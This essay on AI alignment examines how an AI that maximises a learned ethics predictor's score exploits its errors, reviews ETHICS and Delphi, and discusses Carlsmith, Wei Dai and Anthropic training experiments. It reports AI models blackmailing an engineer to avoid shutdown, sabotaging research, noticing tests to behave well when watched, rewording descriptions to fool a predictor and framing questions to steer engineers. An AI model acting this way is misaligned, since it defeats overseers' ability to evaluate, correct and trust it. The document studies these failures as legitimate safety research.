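Suppose that *V* and *e* are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. The AI finds an action that scores 10. Since *V* and *e* have the same distribution and count equally toward the total, their expected values given that score are equal. These must add up to 10, so each is 5, and the action is probably about half as good as it looks.

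More generally, if the variances of *V* and *e* are *v* and *u*, the expected value of an action with score *S* is

*S* × *v* / (*v* + *u*)

This is disappointing but not dangerous, because the action is still much better than average, a higher score still means a better action, and designers who know the two variances can correct every score.

The correction fails if the predictor makes larger errors about some actions than about others. Suppose *V* has a standard deviation of 3. The error also has a standard deviation of 3 for the 95% of actions that resemble the training data, but 9 for the 5% that are unfamiliar. An unfamiliar action is then worth only a tenth of its score on average, since 9 / (9 + 81) = 0.1. Unfamiliar actions are no better or worse than familiar ones, but their scores vary more, so they are overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

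| Score | Chance that the action is unfamiliar | Expected true value | Expected true value if every action were familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 4.3 | 5 |
| 15 | 78% | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 99% | 2.0 | 10 |

Searching for higher-scoring actions improves results up to a score of about 11 and worsens them beyond that. An AI that kept searching until it found an action scoring 20 would do worse on average than one that stopped at 10. Actions involving new kinds of digital mind would mostly belong to the unfamiliar 5%.

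In this example, the AI runs into the predictor's mistakes by accident. The problem is worse if engineers train the AI on the score, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, including anything that fools the predictor. Image classifiers have a well-known weakness of this kind. A change to a picture that is too slight for a person to notice can completely change the classifier's answer. Such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, rarely occur by chance, but a search guided by the classifier's output finds them easily. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image models can still be reliable enough for real-world use. That is true mainly where nobody is searching for their errors, whereas an AI that maximises a predictor's score is searching for the predictor's errors.

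The AI may be able to lower the forecast without choosing a strange action, because it often writes the description that the predictor assesses. Suppose that an average description of the deletion gets a forecast of 70% condemnation, and that rewording typically moves the forecast by 7 points. If the AI tries a thousand descriptions, the lowest forecast will be about 47%. A rule against anything that most ethicists are predicted to condemn would then allow the deletion. The designers could have a separate system write the descriptions, or use the average forecast over all thousand, which would stay near 70%.

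They could also limit how hard the AI searches. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed that an AI choose at random from the best-scoring few percent of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. Of the million arguments, ten exploit a flaw in the evaluator, and a random choice from the top 1% would pick one of those ten only once in a thousand tries. The chosen argument would be less impressive, with an average quality of 1.9 points above the mean instead of the 3.4 that a search could find if the evaluator had no such flaw.

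### ETHICS and Delphi

Researchers have trained models on moral verdicts since at least 2020, when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset with their paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The dataset contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, how pleasant situations are, and everyday right and wrong. Paid online workers wrote most of the examples, and others labelled them. The researchers left out examples the labellers disagreed on, so the models learned only verdicts that people found easy.

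The tests measured how often a model's answers matched the labels. On questions about everyday right and wrong, where guessing would match about half the labels, one of the best models matched about 90%. It matched only about 63% on a harder set, which the researchers had filtered to remove examples that a model could answer from superficial cues.

Hendrycks and colleagues then used a model trained on ETHICS roughly as a constraint. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), AI agents played 25 text adventure games, and the researchers made them less likely to choose any action that the model classed as immoral. The agents did less harm and progressed about as far. But they were poor players choosing from short lists of actions, unlike a capable AI that tries fifty plans until one passes.

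Delphi was closer to an adviser. Anyone could go online, type in an act and get a verdict. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, who described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), trained it on 1.7 million judgments, which included some from ETHICS and came mostly from paid online workers. Other workers accepted about 92% of its answers to test questions. Its verdicts could also change with the circumstances. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

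Members of the public soon found that Delphi rated genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy", and rated a Black man walking towards you at night as more suspicious than a white man doing the same. The researchers updated the model and stressed that nobody should use it for advice. The genocide answer seems to come from the same sensitivity to an act's purpose that made Delphi look good when asked about the bear. Delphi had learned that a good purpose can excuse a bad act, but it hadn't learned which acts are too bad for any purpose to excuse.

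Delphi's 92% accuracy was an average over test questions, but the public was looking for mistakes. Someone who tries 30 questions on a model that is wrong 8% of the time has a 92% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.92³⁰), and people share the worst ones. Delphi is old, and a current model would not approve of genocide because someone added a cheerful clause to the question. But any predictor will be less accurate when someone is searching for its errors than on a sample of questions, and an AI can search much harder than visitors to a website.

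Another group of researchers, led by Zeerak Talat, objected to the project itself, arguing that Delphi turned a description of what some people think into statements about what anyone should do. The same objection would apply to a model that predicted philosophers' verdicts. Delphi and the ETHICS models predicted the verdicts of ordinary people rather than experts.

### Knowing what philosophers would say and acting on it

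An AI needs more from philosophy than verdicts on familiar acts. Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy describes much of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have learned to apply a word such as "honest" to a limited range of situations, much as a model learns from its training data, and philosophers try to work out how it applies outside that range. Sometimes they also revise how a concept applies to familiar cases, as when someone decides that eating meat was wrong all along.

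Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants from AIs "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct way to extend a concept. Like Ana and Ben, two people could start from the same moral practices and reach opposite conclusions about using pigs in medical experiments without either making a mistake. You might still care a great deal that an AI refines those practices the way you would, even if you couldn't describe how you would do it. On this view, teaching an AI philosophy is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics. That leaves the choice of which humans it should resemble, which he compares to choosing whom an AI should be aligned with.

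Carlsmith separates an AI's capability to do such philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability eventually. A superintelligent AI would know how humans would extend their concept of manipulation to a new case, just as a good con artist knows what a victim would object to. The harder problem is making the AI act on that knowledge.

A verdict predictor gives an AI at most the ability to do what ethicists would approve of, not the motivation. Suppose an AI could forecast perfectly how ethicists would judge every possible action. The forecasts would be equally useful for choosing actions ethicists approve of and for hiding its actions from them. Training an AI to forecast accurately rewards it only for its forecasts. To affect its values, designers must also train it to act on those forecasts, for example by using them to constrain or score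 its actions.

### Where subtle philosophy matters

Many of the judgments that safety depends on are easy. Carlsmith observes that it takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, copy itself to outside computers against its developers' wishes or lie about its motives. A crude predictor could recognise that ethicists would condemn those acts. An AI that is unsure about a harder question can often ask someone, and many mistakes about such questions can be corrected later. Unusual cases may also matter less than typical ones. For example, if you value life but doubt that a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, your reasons for doubt may also be reasons to care less about it.

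That argument is weaker for the digital mind. The program is unusual because it lacks a body and can be copied, but if it can suffer, neither feature obviously makes its suffering matter less.

In an earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safety depends mostly on an AI's motives for rejecting dangerous options, rather than on whether it wants the same long-term future as we do. Those motives needn't closely resemble human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the situations the AI meets. This supports using a predictor as a constraint on clearly terrible acts, but not as a score, because a score would have to be right about everything the AI might do. Carlsmith also suggests that concepts are less likely to fail if an AI doesn't maximise them. For example, an AI can avoid lying without trying to be as honest as possible, which might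 involve volunteering hurtful observations to strangers.

Carlsmith's main example of a question that is both subtle and urgent is what counts as manipulation. Nearly everyone would call brainwashing manipulative, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric, and nobody has had to judge an adviser that can predict in detail how each sentence will affect its listener. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs systematically manipulated people, the result could be a permanent catastrophe. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating people can't always find out how by asking them, because they may not understand the situation or there may be no time. The way it asks may also determine the answer. Suppose the AI knows that the company's engineers will approve a plan if it mentions the cost first, and reject it if it mentions the program's requests first. The AI then determines their answer by choosing which to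 mention first.

A verdict predictor could forecast the engineers' answer to each version of the question, but it wouldn't show which version is fair.

Carlsmith would therefore start with AIs that do useful work requiring no subtle philosophy and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the rest. He admits that the problem of manipulation can't be left until later, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. For training, he recommends examples of people applying a concept to a new situation as they face it, rather than the theoretical arguments found in most academic papers. A survey verdict shows even less of this process than a paper does, since it records only the person's conclusion.

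### Dai's reply

Wei Dai commented that Carlsmith's essay understates the difficulties. Dai doubts that existing methods can work when human feedback is slow and expensive and philosophical answers have no final test. AIs could then become better than people at most things while remaining poor or distorted at philosophy, and by then it might be too late to stop. They might also look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. Dai later suggested one narrow way this might be avoided, in which the AIs themselves recognise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause.

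Dai also writes that human evaluations "do not seem safe when subjected to superhuman optimization power". The table of scores shows why this fear is reasonable for an AI that maximises a predictor's output. The risk is much smaller when the predictor is used as an adviser, because nobody is choosing actions to get a favourable output from it.

Dai also objects to the verdicts themselves, because philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, even within one tradition. Designers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or have the AI somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Designers can put off that choice if they use a predictor as an adviser and report several traditions' verdicts side by side, but they have to make it before they train an AI on a single score.

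Dai has argued elsewhere that morality is largely a status game in which people adopt views that win respect, and that they seldom admit this because doing so would lose them respect. If Dai is right, a survey of ethicists partly measures which answers are respectable in the profession. An AI trained to match the survey would learn to give respectable answers, including about digital minds, and might never learn how ethicists act in private.

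### Right actions and the reasons for them

Experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer some evidence on whether an AI that learns the right verdicts behaves well in other situations. Its researchers had found that AI models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop this, mostly in experiments on older models.

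They first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the AI declining to do so. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

They then changed the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its ethical obligations as it declined. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. The AI's actions were right in both sets of examples, so the improvement most likely came from the added reasoning. But even this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of the model.

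Training on ethical advice generalized better. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI helped the user think through the choice. The AI never had to act, so the examples were quite unlike the tests. Yet 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

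The advice had to be good for the training to work well. Claude had rewritten each response to fit *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for it. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

Documents about the constitution also helped, especially alongside stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards.

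Examples of right actions without good reasons are the closest thing in these experiments to a list of verdicts. The verdicts were uncontroversial and the training cases closely resembled the test cases, yet the model misbehaved 15% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that matching verdicts is a poor way to teach an AI even values that nobody disputes. But it comes from one company's work on a few models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the better methods work.

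### The same verdicts, different values

A list of verdicts is also compatible with many different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers intended them to have, before the usual training on good behaviour. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values even when their behavioural training was identical.

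The same could happen with verdicts about digital minds. Suppose every being in the training cases either has experiences and asks to continue, or does neither. One model might learn that experiences matter and another that requests matter, and both would match every training verdict. They would give different verdicts on a program that can suffer but never asks for anything.

Test scores can hide such differences, especially if the model recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like its blackmail tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests was 0%, largely because the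 model had become better at noticing tests. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with noticing tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Practising on test-like scenarios may have helped the model to recognise tests, but neither account establishes that.

Training aimed at a test can also work elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to improve models' scores on public safety benchmarks for ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

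This is encouraging for problems that a benchmark can measure. The agents could try many methods because they could test which ones worked, and a further test could show whether the improvement was real. For a disputed moral question, both tests would consist of people's verdicts, so success on both would show only that the AI had become better at agreeing with those people.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the success of the advice examples, since a method can work well against blackmail even if most attempts to shape character fall short. But the update came seven months after those results, from a team that investigates misbehaviour in newer models, and it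 is a reason not to expect a good set of examples to determine how an AI behaves everywhere.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for training on reasons because a model could learn to write admirable explanations while deciding on other grounds. In the experiments with ethical advice, the reasons were explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. The training also lowered rates of blackmail, so it changed more than the explanations, at least in those tests. To find out what a newer model bases its decisions on, researchers increasingly have to examine its internal activity as well as its words.

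Nobody has yet compared an AI trained on philosophers' predicted verdicts with one trained on their arguments. The tests of blackmail and sabotage can't replace that comparison, because hardly any ethicist defends either, whereas ethicists might well disagree about the digital mind. Training on arguments would also have a weakness, because the principles philosophers endorse can depend on the order in which they read the cases, as in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first experiment. An AI that learned from an affected philosopher's explanation would apply her principle to the next digital mind, even if she would have cited a different principle after reading the same cases in reverse order.
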